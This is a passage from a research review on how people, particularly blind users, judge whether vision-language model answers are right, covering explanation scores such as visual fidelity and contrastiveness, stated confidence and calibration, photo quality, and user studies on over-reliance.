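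On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They had little to go on besides general knowledge and the model's text. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones, using the area under the curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement would give 1. With ordinary explanations, people scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The explanations therefore did not convey much of the information in those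 probabilities.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations' length and wording. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a stated level of confidence.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident when there was no reasoning. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word ones, and a statistical test moderately favoured there being no difference.

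People were also much less confident after "I am not sure" than after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". The researchers assigned these phrases regardless of whether the answer was likely to be right, so following them could not improve anyone's judgement.

They then selected the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, and found that people's estimates tracked correctness better than they had with ordinary explanations. This was a reanalysis of existing responses, not a new test with matched wording. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know a better one, though recognising the doubt may be enough for the man with the medicine bottle.

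Small changes in an answer's wording can greatly affect how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% for "I am sure it's". The unhedged "I would answer it's" also got 68%. The percentages all appear to be multiples of four, as they would be with 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the gap between 4% and 84% is too large to be explained that way.

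Hedges also affect people who are trying to answer a question of their own. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges, such as the one in the title, made people less confident in the system and less inclined to agree with it, and made their own answers more accurate. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

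General warnings work differently because they apply equally to every answer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who received information about the risks of AI health answers reported less trust in language models than people who did not, but their confidence in their decisions about relying on the answers stayed about the same. A general warning may lower someone's opinion of an app without helping them decide whether to rely on a particular answer.

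### What the picture itself adds

Sieker's participants mostly noticed wrong answers, while Steyvers' participants could barely tell them from right ones. The picture may not explain this difference, because the comparison is indirect. The studies used different questions and models, and participants rated abilities from 1 to 5 in one study and estimated probabilities in the other. Neither study varied access to an image. Ray and colleagues hid the secret image in every game, and He and colleagues withheld the image from all participants in their user study.

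A direct test would give all participants the same answers and explanations about the same photos, but show the photos only to a randomly chosen group. It would count over-reliance and under-reliance separately. A third group could see blurred photos, which would resemble the partial access that some people with low vision have.

Among experiments with text, Si's comes closest to this comparison, because people saw an explanation either with or without its source. It probably understates how much a sighted person gains from seeing a photo, because the ten passages came to almost 1,900 words, while reading a label takes a second or two. Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze studies also suggest that people check more when checking is easy. Reading the passages may be more comparable to interpreting a photo that requires expertise, such as an X-ray.

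People who can see the input can reject a particular claim using evidence from outside the model. They still have to look at the right part of the input, and many of those who accepted the figure of 30 baseball teams evidently did not. Seeing the input also does not reveal why the model failed, as the greyscale images showed. Without the input, people can still notice that an explanation contradicts itself or fails to support its answer. Almost all the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current apps, and newer models may produce fewer contradictions for people to notice.

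## How well the cues track correct answers

Measuring how well a cue tracks correct answers doesn't require users. Researchers collect a model's answers, mark each one right or wrong, and compare the cues that came with the right answers to those that came with the wrong ones. He et al. did this for explanations of answers about images.

The researchers tested two small open models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each model answered 500 questions from each of three collections and explained its answers. A-OKVQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday photos, and answering them takes some general knowledge. VizWiz has questions asked by blind people, without answer options. The researchers excluded VizWiz photos for which the sighted annotators' majority answer was "unanswerable". MMMU-Pro has exam-style questions on many academic subjects, with ten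 options each.

The researchers first scored the explanations with three existing measures that use only the text and run from 0 to 1. Simulatability measures how strongly the explanation supports the model's answer when the answer is blanked out. Informativeness measures whether the explanation adds anything to the question and answer. Plausibility measures how well the explanation fits common sense, as estimated by a model built for that purpose. The "noon" explanation scored 0.98 for simulatability, 1.00 for informativeness and 0.88 for plausibility.

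The explanation for a wrong answer can score higher on plausibility and simulatability than the explanation for a right one. LLaVA correctly identified the icing on some cupcakes but mistook bacon bits for spices. The explanation for "spices" scored 0.57 for plausibility and almost 1 for simulatability, while the explanation for "icing" scored 0.47 and 0.39.

### Checking an explanation against the picture

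He and colleagues added two measures of their own. Visual fidelity is the share of an explanation's visual claims that a second model confirms against the image. The calculation has three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the question, the answer and the explanation, and writes yes/no questions about the visual details that the explanation mentions. It words them so that "yes" confirms the detail.
2. A verifier, which is also GPT-4o unless stated otherwise, receives each question with the image and answers yes or no.
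3. The score is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of questions.

If an explanation says that a person is wearing a helmet because they are cycling on a busy street, a suitable question is "Is the street in the image busy with traffic?" A question about whether the cyclist worries about head injuries is unsuitable because it can't be answered from the image. The "noon" explanation scored 0.50 because the building does have a clock, but the shadows do not show the sun at its peak.

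Contrastiveness is how far the explanation supports the given answer rather than its plausible alternatives:

1. GPT-4o masks every mention of the answer options in the explanation.
2. It combines the question with each option to make a statement, such as "The photo reflects noon."
3. Another model estimates, for each statement, the probability that the masked explanation implies it.
4. The score is the probability for the chosen answer divided by the sum of the probabilities for all the options.

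For the "noon" explanation, the probabilities were 0.01 for morning, 0.98 for noon and 0.72 for afternoon, and dawn added next to nothing. The model estimates each probability separately, so they need not add up to 1. The score is therefore

0.98 / (0.01 + 0.98 + 0.72) ≈ 0.57

With the word "noon" hidden, bright light and a clock with no time given support "afternoon" almost as well as "noon". Multiplying the two scores gives 0.50 × 0.57, or about 0.29, which is a much better warning than the simulatability score of 0.98.

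Simulatability is nearly the same as the numerator of the contrastiveness fraction. Contrastiveness adds a comparison with other answers, which Fok and Weld's example of a maze with three exits suggested people would need. Visual fidelity is meant to catch fabricated details, while contrastiveness is meant to catch omissions. Neither accounts for how much a claim matters. For example, an explanation with three true but trivial claims and one false claim that decides the answer still has a visual fidelity of 0.75.

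### How far apart right and wrong answers score

Discriminability is the mean score on right answers minus the mean score on wrong ones. If right answers average 0.70 and wrong ones 0.60, it is 0.10. A value of zero means that the averages are the same, and a negative value means that wrong answers score higher. The researchers also calculated expected calibration error by treating each score as if it were a stated confidence. These are the averages over the three models and three collections:

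| Measure | Discriminability (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.004 | 0.357 |
| Plausibility | 0.011 | 0.275 |
| Simulatability | 0.100 | 0.347 |
| Visual fidelity | 0.106 | 0.279 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.119 | 0.254 |
| Visual fidelity × contrastiveness | 0.161 | 0.234 |

Plausibility hardly differed between right and wrong answers, so a blind user who accepts an answer because its reasons make sense is probably relying on a cue that barely tracks correctness. The informativeness result is weaker evidence about detail as a cue, because the measure counted any explanation with at least one new piece of information as fully informative. It could not distinguish a thorough explanation from a sparse one.

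On average, visual fidelity did only slightly better than simulatability, although it uses the image and simulatability does not. Visual fidelity had the higher discriminability on VizWiz, which contains blind people's own photos (0.102 compared with 0.039), but simulatability did better on A-OKVQA (0.150 compared with 0.115). The product of visual fidelity and contrastiveness reached 0.301 on A-OKVQA but only 0.056 on VizWiz.

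These comparisons are rough because discriminability depends on how widely a measure spreads its scores. If every right answer scored 0.52 and every wrong answer scored 0.50, the measure would separate them perfectly but have a discriminability of only 0.02. The AUC that Steyvers and colleagues used avoids this problem because it depends only on which answers score higher.

Visual fidelity was no better calibrated than plausibility, mainly because of MMMU-Pro. On those exam questions, its calibration error was 0.501, compared with 0.327 for plausibility. A model can describe a diagram accurately but reason badly about it, and its wrong answer then gets a high visual fidelity score. Visual fidelity had the lower error on the other two collections, where more of the difficulty lies in perceiving the image.

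A useless measure can also have a low calibration error. Qwen answered 84.8% of the A-OKVQA questions correctly, so a measure that gave every explanation a score of 1 would have an error of 1 − 0.848, or 0.152. Informativeness had exactly that error and a discriminability of zero. The product of visual fidelity and contrastiveness had nearly the same error, 0.154, but a discriminability of 0.315. Of the two, only the product could help someone decide which answers to reject.

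### Problems with the measurements

For GPT-4o on VizWiz, the product had a discriminability of −0.082, so answers marked wrong scored higher than answers marked right. Contrastiveness and all three text-only measures were also negative, and visual fidelity was barely positive at 0.024. He et al. attribute these results to flaws in the answer key. In one case, sighted annotators had described a photo with phrases such as "tall buildings", and GPT-4o's answer, "downtown Toronto", was marked wrong even though a Toronto-Dominion bank logo was visible on one of the towers. An expert inspected 20 of GPT-4o's supposed errors with a visual fidelity above 0.9 and judged 12 of them valid.

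That explanation is reasonable, but 20 cases are not enough to prove it. The expert looked only at supposed errors with high scores, where wrongly marked answers are most likely, so the 60% does not apply to the rest. The researchers do not report discriminability recalculated with the corrected marks. In the same inspection, only three of 20 supposed LLaVA errors with a visual fidelity above 0.9 were valid answers. The other 17 were real errors with nearly perfect scores.

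VizWiz questions come without answer options, so GPT-4o wrote three wrong but plausible answers to each question for the contrastiveness score, after seeing the image and the correct answer. An app could not calculate the score this way because a real user does not have the correct answer. The app could instead generate alternatives to the model's own answer, but when that answer was wrong, the right one might not be among them.

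When the researchers replaced the original A-OKVQA options with generated alternatives, the discriminability of contrastiveness fell from 0.248 to 0.111 for GPT-4o, and by similar amounts for the other two models. They attribute the fall to harder alternatives, such as "buttercream" instead of "paint" when the answer is "frosting". But an app that answers open questions would also have to distinguish frosting from buttercream. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to what contrastiveness could do in practice, though they may still be too high because GPT-4o had the correct answers.

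Another doubt about visual fidelity is that GPT-4o was checking much weaker models. Averaged over the three collections, the discriminability of visual fidelity was about 0.20 for LLaVA, 0.05 for Qwen and 0.07 for GPT-4o itself. If the verifier is better at interpreting images than the model it checks, the user could just ask the verifier the original question.

He and colleagues partly answer this by repeating the check with smaller verifiers on A-OKVQA and VizWiz. With Qwen as the verifier, average discriminability rose from 0.109 to 0.154. It was also clearly positive for GPT-4o's explanations, so a weaker model can usefully check a stronger one. But with Gemma-3n-E4B, another small open model, the average fell to 0.061, and on VizWiz GPT-4o's right answers scored slightly lower than its wrong ones. The researchers overstate the result when they call visual fidelity stable across verifiers,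 since the average with Qwen was more than double the average with Gemma.

The checking step seems to work well with GPT-4o. Three experts reviewed 210 verification questions from 100 explanations. They found that 95.2% of the questions matched the explanation and image, and that 95.0% of the verifier's answers were correct. The score is coarse because there were about two questions per explanation, and with two questions it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

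### What the picture contributes to an explanation

*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that true details in an explanation show that the model based its answer on the picture. Parcalabescu and Frank estimated how much the text and the image contributed to the output of four open models with 7 billion parameters each.

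They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who contributed to it. Here the contributors are the pieces of the input, meaning the words and image patches. A piece's Shapley value is its average effect on the probability of the model's output, over different combinations of the other pieces. Parcalabescu and Frank added up the sizes of these effects for the text, Φ_T, and for the image, Φ_I. The text's share is then

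Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

On a standard collection of questions about photos, the text's share was between 85% and 97% when the models gave answers. Across the tests, it was 1 to 30 percentage points lower when they gave explanations, so the image contributed more to the explanations than to the answers. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model would use the image little to reach an answer but more to justify it.

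An explanation may therefore describe the photo accurately even though those details had little to do with the answer. This may be one reason why visual fidelity is only a modest guide to correctness. However, a small share for the image does not prove that the model ignored it. A model needs most of the words in "What colour is the bottle?" to know what to look for, while a few patches of the image may be enough to answer it. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers analysed only 100 examples from each collection.

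In another of their tests, the models were less accurate at judging a single caption than at choosing between two. Given an image with a true caption and a slightly altered false one, they picked the true caption 79% to 88% of the time. When they had to say whether a single caption matched the image, three of the four were right only 50% to 59% of the time, and the newest was right 76% of the time. One model rejected every caption. This matters for the choice of a verifier because visual fidelity depends on judging single claims. A verifier that always gave the same answer would give every explanation the same score, zero if the answer was "no" and 1 if it was "yes". GPT-4o did much better in the experts' review, but a developer who chose a cheaper verifier would have to test it first.

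### The model's own confidence

A model's confidence can also serve as a cue. One measure of confidence is the probability the model assigned to its answer. Steyvers et al. used this measure for text, and He et al. used it for LLaVA, based on the first token of the answer. On A-OKVQA, LLaVA's probabilities had a discriminability of 0.252 and a calibration error of 0.046, which was lower than that of any explanation score. On MMMU-Pro, their discriminability fell to 0.055, which was not statistically significant, and their calibration error rose to 0.356. The product of visual fidelity and contrastiveness did better on MMMU-Pro, with a discriminability of 0.090 and a calibration error of 0.144.

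Asking LLaVA whether its answer was correct worked worse on both collections. On MMMU-Pro, the resulting confidence had a calibration error of 0.772, so it was a poor guide to how often the model was right.

Users normally see neither kind of number, but they can ask a model to state its confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, told models to reason step by step and then give an answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%. These are some of their results on MMMU-Pro and on MathVision, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams:

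| Model | MMMU-Pro: accuracy | MMMU-Pro: calibration error | MathVision: accuracy | MathVision: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 40.8% | 0.580 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |

Most of the models were overconfident. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. For GPT-4.1, this sum is about 97% on both sets, although it got 65% of the answers right on one and 43% on the other. A user could therefore have learned almost nothing from its stated confidence about which set was harder. By the same arithmetic, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was more confident on the harder set, at about 99%, compared with at most 93% on the easier one.

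OpenAI's o3 did much better. A model's average confidence can differ from its accuracy by at most its calibration error, so o3's average confidence on MMMU-Pro was at least 69%. On the hardest video questions that Xuan and colleagues used, o3 was right 42% of the time with a calibration error of 0.09, so its average confidence was at most 51%. It must therefore have stated lower confidence on the harder questions.

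Xuan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the way o3 and o4-mini work with the image while they reason. This is hard to test because OpenAI has not published the details. The improvement was also uneven. On MathVista, another set of mathematical problems, o3 had an error of 0.242 and o4-mini had an error of 0.388. OpenAI released both models in 2025, and several generations have followed, so the figures are a better guide to what can go wrong than to how current apps behave.

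Pictures seem to make overconfidence worse. The researchers gave the models the same problems in two forms, for example a mathematical function as a graph or as an equation. On the mathematical problems, GPT-4.1 had a calibration error of 0.111 with images and 0.007 with text. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the errors were 0.353 and 0.008. So people who have learned to trust a model's stated confidence about text should not assume that it is as reliable for a photo.

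Changing the instructions helped a little. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B to describe the image and rate its confidence in the description, then to take that rating into account when answering the question. Calibration error fell from 0.431 to 0.365, and accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.0%. An app could do this and the user would notice only a delay, but the confidence it reported would still be far too high.

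Models rarely state their confidence as a percentage in ordinary use, and people judge it from their tone. Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, reports on a study by researchers in Copenhagen and Edinburgh that included pictures with too little information for a reliable answer. Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, says "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers", but the article gives no figures for this. The study appears to be *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025), which tested 12 openly available models on tasks such as answering visually impaired people's questions about their photos and reading Braille.

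Søgaard's remark fits the estimates for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The estimates for GPT-4.1 differ slightly. They suggest that its answers sound equally confident on easy and hard questions, so users can't tell from the tone when a question is hard. The results for o3 show that not every model follows this pattern.

### When the photo is poor

Photo quality is a cue from outside the model's text. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, measured how it affects models' recognition of household products. They selected VizWiz photos of products, 729 of them clear and 1,130 with problems such as blur, bad framing or rotation. They asked four models to describe each product, then checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand. They counted a description as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, without serious invented details.

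| Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| One problem | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several problems | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

For GPT-4.1, blur alone reduced accuracy to 78.3%, bad framing alone to 83.6% and rotation alone to 89.1%. Accuracy was lowest, at 57.3%, when photos were both blurred and rotated. Rounded labels did little harm. GPT-4.1 identified 98.8% of the products with rounded labels in clear photos, whereas the older reading aids mentioned earlier recognised only 13% of the words on curved surfaces. The tasks differ, however, because a model can often identify a can of soup from its brand name without reading the small print.

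Often, only part of the description was wrong. Llama shortened the name of a sweet, "Chewy Lemonhead & Friends", to "Lemon Head". Molmo read the word "organics" on a carton of O Organics almond milk but gave the brand as Horizon Organic. A person who couldn't see the photo would have little reason to question either description.

Clear photos accounted for 718 (46%) of GPT-4.1's 1,564 correct descriptions but only 11 (4%) of its 295 incorrect ones. They were therefore about 12 times as common among correct descriptions as among incorrect ones. The same ratio for detail was 1.3 in the earlier, invented example of the man with the medicine bottle. If he needed to be 90% sure which product he was holding, he could rely on GPT-4.1's answer when the photo was clear but not when it was poor.

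That ratio probably exaggerates the strength of the cue. It depends on the mix of clear and poor photos, which the researchers chose, and they left out many photos with mild or disputed problems. However, they also left out the worst photos by keeping only those that most of the sighted annotators could describe, which underestimates how much poor quality matters. Sighted people judged the quality of the photos, but a blind user would need an app to judge it and report the result.

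If the app doesn't report that parts of the image were unreadable, the user cannot tell what the model relied on instead. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) studied a related question by giving models an image and a text that supported different answers, then making one of the two sources harder to read. One test paired a chart with a report that contradicted it. Degrading the chart moved all six open models scored further towards the report than degrading the report moved them towards the chart. Two recent commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, showed the same pattern in their answers.

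On arithmetic problems, where the image was a picture of a written problem, five of the six open models instead reduced their reliance on degraded text more than on a degraded image. The weight a model gives an unclear image therefore depends on the task. Ghosh and colleagues did not test phone photos, but a question such as "Is this the 6mg box?" also supplies text that suggests an answer. If the label is blurred, a "yes" may be based more on the question than on the photo. Asking "What dose is on this box?" would at least keep the expected answer out of the text.

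## Experiments with sighted people kept from the image

He and colleagues tested their scores on people, because a score can separate right answers from wrong ones on average and still be of no use to the person who reads it. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw a question, LLaVA's answer and its explanation, but never the image, and most also saw a score. Participants chose between "correct", "incorrect" and "unsure".

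One question was "What is the descriptive word for this surface?", with the options barren, crowded, minimalist and empty. The right answer was "crowded". LLaVA answered "empty", explaining that there were no other objects on the surface and that a black cat sitting in front of a computer screen made it look emptier. A reader without the image might notice that the cat and the screen fit badly with an empty surface. The explanation scored 0.50 for visual fidelity and 0.39 for contrastiveness, so anyone shown the product of the two would have seen about 20%.

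### The task and the payment

He and colleagues took 100 questions from A-OKVQA and 100 from VizWiz. LLaVA had answered half of each set wrongly, compared with its usual error rates of about 30% on A-OKVQA and 44% on VizWiz. Thirty people saw each version of the display, and each person judged LLaVA's answers to ten questions without being told that five were right and five were wrong. Each version therefore produced 300 judgments, three per question. There were 14 versions for A-OKVQA and three for VizWiz, and each person saw only one, so the experiment needed 510 people.

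Participants could not answer until a timer ran out. The timer allowed enough time to read the explanation at 238 words a minute, plus ten seconds for everything else. This came to about 25 seconds for the explanation about the cat. A correct judgment earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and answering "unsure" did not change the payment. Participants kept their base payment of two dollars regardless of losses.

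Under these rules, someone who thought an answer was 55% likely to be right would gain on average by accepting it. "Unsure" was almost never the best choice, which may be why people chose it in only 6% to 14% of judgments. Someone who needs to be 90% sure an answer is right before taking medicine would choose "unsure" far more often.

### What the scores changed

These are the main results:

| Questions | Shown with the explanation | Unsure | Accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
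|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | Nothing | 8.7% | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A-OKVQA | Random number | 14.3% | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| A-OKVQA | Visual fidelity | 7.3% | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| A-OKVQA | Contrastiveness | 9.0% | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| A-OKVQA | Both scores | 10.7% | 66.4% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
| A-OKVQA | Average of the two | 7.3% | 66.2% | 52.7% | 10.0% |
| A-OKVQA | Product of the two | 9.3% | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |
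| VizWiz | Nothing | 7.3% | 59.4% | 55.3% | 20.0% |
| VizWiz | Visual fidelity | 9.3% | 64.7% | 44.7% | 19.3% |

The columns have different denominators. The unsure rate is a share of all 300 judgments, and accuracy is a share of only those in which the person accepted or rejected the answer. Over-reliance is the share of the 150 judgments on wrong answers in which the person accepted the answer, and under-reliance is the share of the 150 judgments on right answers in which the person rejected it. He and colleagues write that they excluded the "unsure" responses, but their over-reliance and under-reliance figures are consistent only if those responses are included.

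On A-OKVQA, the product score raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and lowered over-reliance by 15.4 points and under-reliance by 5.3. The improvement came mainly from people rejecting more wrong answers, while their treatment of right answers hardly changed. Converted from percentages to counts, the results show that people who saw only the explanation accepted 118 of the 150 right answers, accepted 91 of the 150 wrong ones, and rejected 44 of the wrong ones. People who also saw the product score accepted 122 right answers, accepted 68 wrong ones, and rejected 69 wrong ones.

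Without a score, people accepted right answers about 1.3 times as often as wrong ones, which is no better than the ratio for detail in the invented example of the medicine bottle. The product raised the ratio to about 1.8. If an app is right 80% of the time and people judge its answers this well, an answer they accept is about 84% likely to be right without the score and 88% likely with it. Both figures are below the 90% that the man with the bottle needed.

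The artificial error rate also affects the results. If LLaVA had been right 69.6% of the time, as it was on the full set of A-OKVQA questions, and people had treated right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment, they would have been right in about 69% of the cases they decided with only the explanation, no better than if they had accepted every answer. With the product, they would have been right in about 78%.

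The main result, a gain of 11.1 points in accuracy, is unlikely to be due to chance, because the difference between two groups of this size has a standard error of about four points. Visual fidelity's gain of 3.8 points on A-OKVQA could easily be noise. The true standard error is probably larger, because ten judgments by one person are not independent. He and colleagues report a margin of 2.7 points for the over-reliance rate of 60.7%, but 91 out of 150 judgments gives a standard error of about four points.

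No group in the VizWiz experiment saw the product of the visual fidelity and contrastiveness scores, because the contrastiveness scores did not yet exist when the researchers chose the questions. The experiment therefore lacks the result that matters most for photos taken by blind people. Showing visual fidelity alone had a larger effect on VizWiz than on A-OKVQA. It raised accuracy by 5.3 points and lowered over-reliance by 10.6 points, while under-reliance barely changed.

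### Any number makes people more careful

One group saw a number drawn at random, labelled as the AI's confidence that its explanation was correct. They accepted fewer wrong answers than the group without a number (76 instead of 91) but also fewer right ones (104 instead of 118), and their accuracy stayed at about 60%. A random number averages 50%, which may look low to people who expect an AI to be right most of the time.

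About two-thirds of the fall in over-reliance could therefore have come from showing any number at all. The product lowered over-reliance by only 5.4 points more than the random number did, a difference that could be due to chance. Its advantage over the random number was larger on the other two measures, with accuracy 10.3 points higher and under-reliance 9.3 points lower. The fall in over-reliance, which He and colleagues report in their abstract, is thus weaker evidence for their scores than the rise in accuracy. VizWiz had no random group, so it is unclear how much of the fall in over-reliance there depended on the content of the score.

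The researchers also showed people the same numbers under different labels, describing the product as the AI's confidence that the explanation was correct, that it accurately described the image, or that it ruled out the other choices. Accuracy was 70.2%, 67.5% and 68.5%, respectively, and over-reliance stayed between 44% and 46%. He and colleagues conclude that people respond to the numbers rather than the labels.

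That is mostly fair, though they plot only accuracy and over-reliance. Under-reliance on the product was 8.7% when it was labelled as plain confidence and 16.0% when it was labelled as accuracy about the image. Accuracy with contrastiveness was 64.1% under its own name and 69.1% when it was labelled as plain confidence. With 30 people in each group, differences of this size may be due to chance, but they are as large as some of the effects the researchers treat as improvements.

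If the name makes little difference, people should rely on a badly calibrated number just as they rely on a good one, and be misled. Someone who sees "90%" cannot tell whether it came from a check of the picture, the model's estimate of its own accuracy or a random number generator without seeing the image or a record of many past answers. Stated confidence as inflated as GPT-4.1's would push them towards accepting nearly every answer.

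In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of bad calibration. In their first experiment, 126 people chose which of three cities a photo showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and chose again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

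Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence. As a group, they adopted wrong suggestions 41% of the time, compared with 28% for people with a well-calibrated AI. The AI's help also improved their accuracy less, by 7.2 points instead of 11.9. The underconfident AI made people reject more of its correct suggestions. All these people could see the photos, although a photo may not help someone much if they don't recognise the city.

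In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about the AI's calibration and gave them feedback on each practice question. This time, 74% recognised that the AI was overconfident. But participants also trusted its answers less and rejected more of its good suggestions, so their final results did not improve. A warning that an app's percentages run too high may therefore help little by itself, because people still have to decide what to do with each percentage.

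### Showing the evidence in words

A number does not show which claim is doubtful. In other versions of the display, He and colleagues replaced the visual fidelity score with up to two details that the verifier had confirmed and up to two that it had not. For the explanation about the cat, the display might list the cat as confirmed and the lack of other objects as unconfirmed.

When people were given words instead of the number, accuracy on A-OKVQA rose from 62.9% to 68.6%, and over-reliance fell from 58.7% to 45.3%. On VizWiz, which consists of blind people's photos, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 69.1%, the best result on that dataset. Under-reliance also fell there, from 19.3% to 13.3%. People can judge from a doubtful detail, but not from a percentage, whether the doubt concerns something the answer depends on.

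Words worked less well for contrastiveness. The display listed any other answer option that the explanation supported with a probability of at least 0.5. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 61.3%, and under-reliance rose from 8.7% to 16.0%. He and colleagues do not explain why, but one possible reason is that the list loses information. Suppose an explanation supports its own answer with a probability of 0.2 and each of three alternatives with 0.3. Its contrastiveness is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18, but the list is empty, so a reader might think the explanation doesn't support any of the alternatives. Showing both qualities in words gave 67.2% accuracy, close to the 66.4% for showing both as numbers.

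The form of an explanation may matter less to people who have other evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people assessed claims with documents in front of them, and the kinds of explanation did not have the different effects the researchers had expected. Nearly everyone who got no explanation mentioned using the documents. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had no comparable evidence.

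### Is calibration what makes a score useful?

He et al. compared four kinds of score under the same label: visual fidelity, contrastiveness, their average and their product. Scores with lower calibration error led to better decisions, and calibration error explained about 60% of the variance in both accuracy and over-reliance.

The comparison has only four points, one for each kind of score, and a correlation as strong as the one for accuracy would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time. On the same 100 questions, the plausibility of LLaVA's explanations had a calibration error of 0.075, well below the product's 0.133, so plausibility would have been the best score to show if calibration error were what mattered. No group saw it, but it probably would not have helped, because it barely differed between right and wrong answers on the full question set.

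The choice of questions also favoured the product. Multiplying two numbers below 1 gives a lower number, which suits a set in which half the answers are wrong. The product was better calibrated than the average on these questions (0.133 compared with 0.227), but worse on the full A-OKVQA set (0.164 compared with 0.109), where LLaVA was right 69.6% of the time. The product still separated right answers from wrong ones more widely on the full set, so it may well remain the better score, but an app would have to adjust the product's level to the model's real error rate.

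### What the explanation itself adds

Everyone in the main experiment saw an explanation, so its results cannot show the effect of seeing one. To measure that effect, He and colleagues ran a second study in which people judged each answer three times: first with only the question and answer, then with the explanation, and finally with a score as well. Only the last judgment affected their pay.

Seven groups judged LLaVA's answers on A-OKVQA, and until the last stage all of them saw the same kinds of information. Pooling their roughly 2,090 judgments gives these results:

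| What people had seen | Unsure | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 71% | 59% |
| Answer and explanation | 24% | 61% |
| Answer, explanation and score | 7% | 63% |

The explanation made people far more willing to decide, but their decisions were barely more accurate. They made about 970 more decisions with it, about 600 of them right and 370 wrong. Some of the extra decisions were probably on harder questions, so the explanations may have helped more than the small change in accuracy suggests. Even so, a blind user who would not have decided after hearing only the answer may act on a wrong answer after hearing the reasons.

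He et al. say that accuracy rises as people become less unsure, but in two of the seven groups it was lower at the end than at the start. The groups also differed after the explanation, before they saw any scores, with accuracy ranging from 54.8% to 63.9% and the share of unsure judgments from 17% to 38%. Small differences between versions of the display in the main study therefore deserve little weight.

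In two more groups, people judged answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B to VizWiz questions. Showing visual fidelity as a number did not improve their accuracy, which went from 65.7% to 65.1%, while describing it in words raised accuracy from 65.2% to 67.5%. On VizWiz, visual fidelity separated LLaVA's right and wrong answers much better than Qwen's, so the number was less informative about Qwen's answers. The benefit for VizWiz in the main study may therefore depend on having a weak model and a much stronger verifier.

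Other experiments have found that explanations raise confidence more than accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles, then saw an AI's answer, and then an explanation, either as a heat map or in words. They could see the puzzles throughout and knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose when they saw the answer and then levelled off, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

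In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants could switch from their own decision to an AI's suggestion. When given written explanations, those with no experience of AI switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Those with experience switched in 51.1% and 36.9% of cases, respectively. Experience seems to have made participants better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones, but also more likely to reject correct ones.

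An explanation that shows part of the image can make the answer verifiable, in Fok and Weld's terms. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) describes a system that marks the region of a document where it found its answer. Participants who saw only these visual explanations could often read the right answer themselves, and could tell correct predictions from incorrect ones without knowing how many were wrong. A blind person can't inspect the marked region, and if an app reads it aloud, that reading also comes from a model.

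### Sighted people as stand-ins

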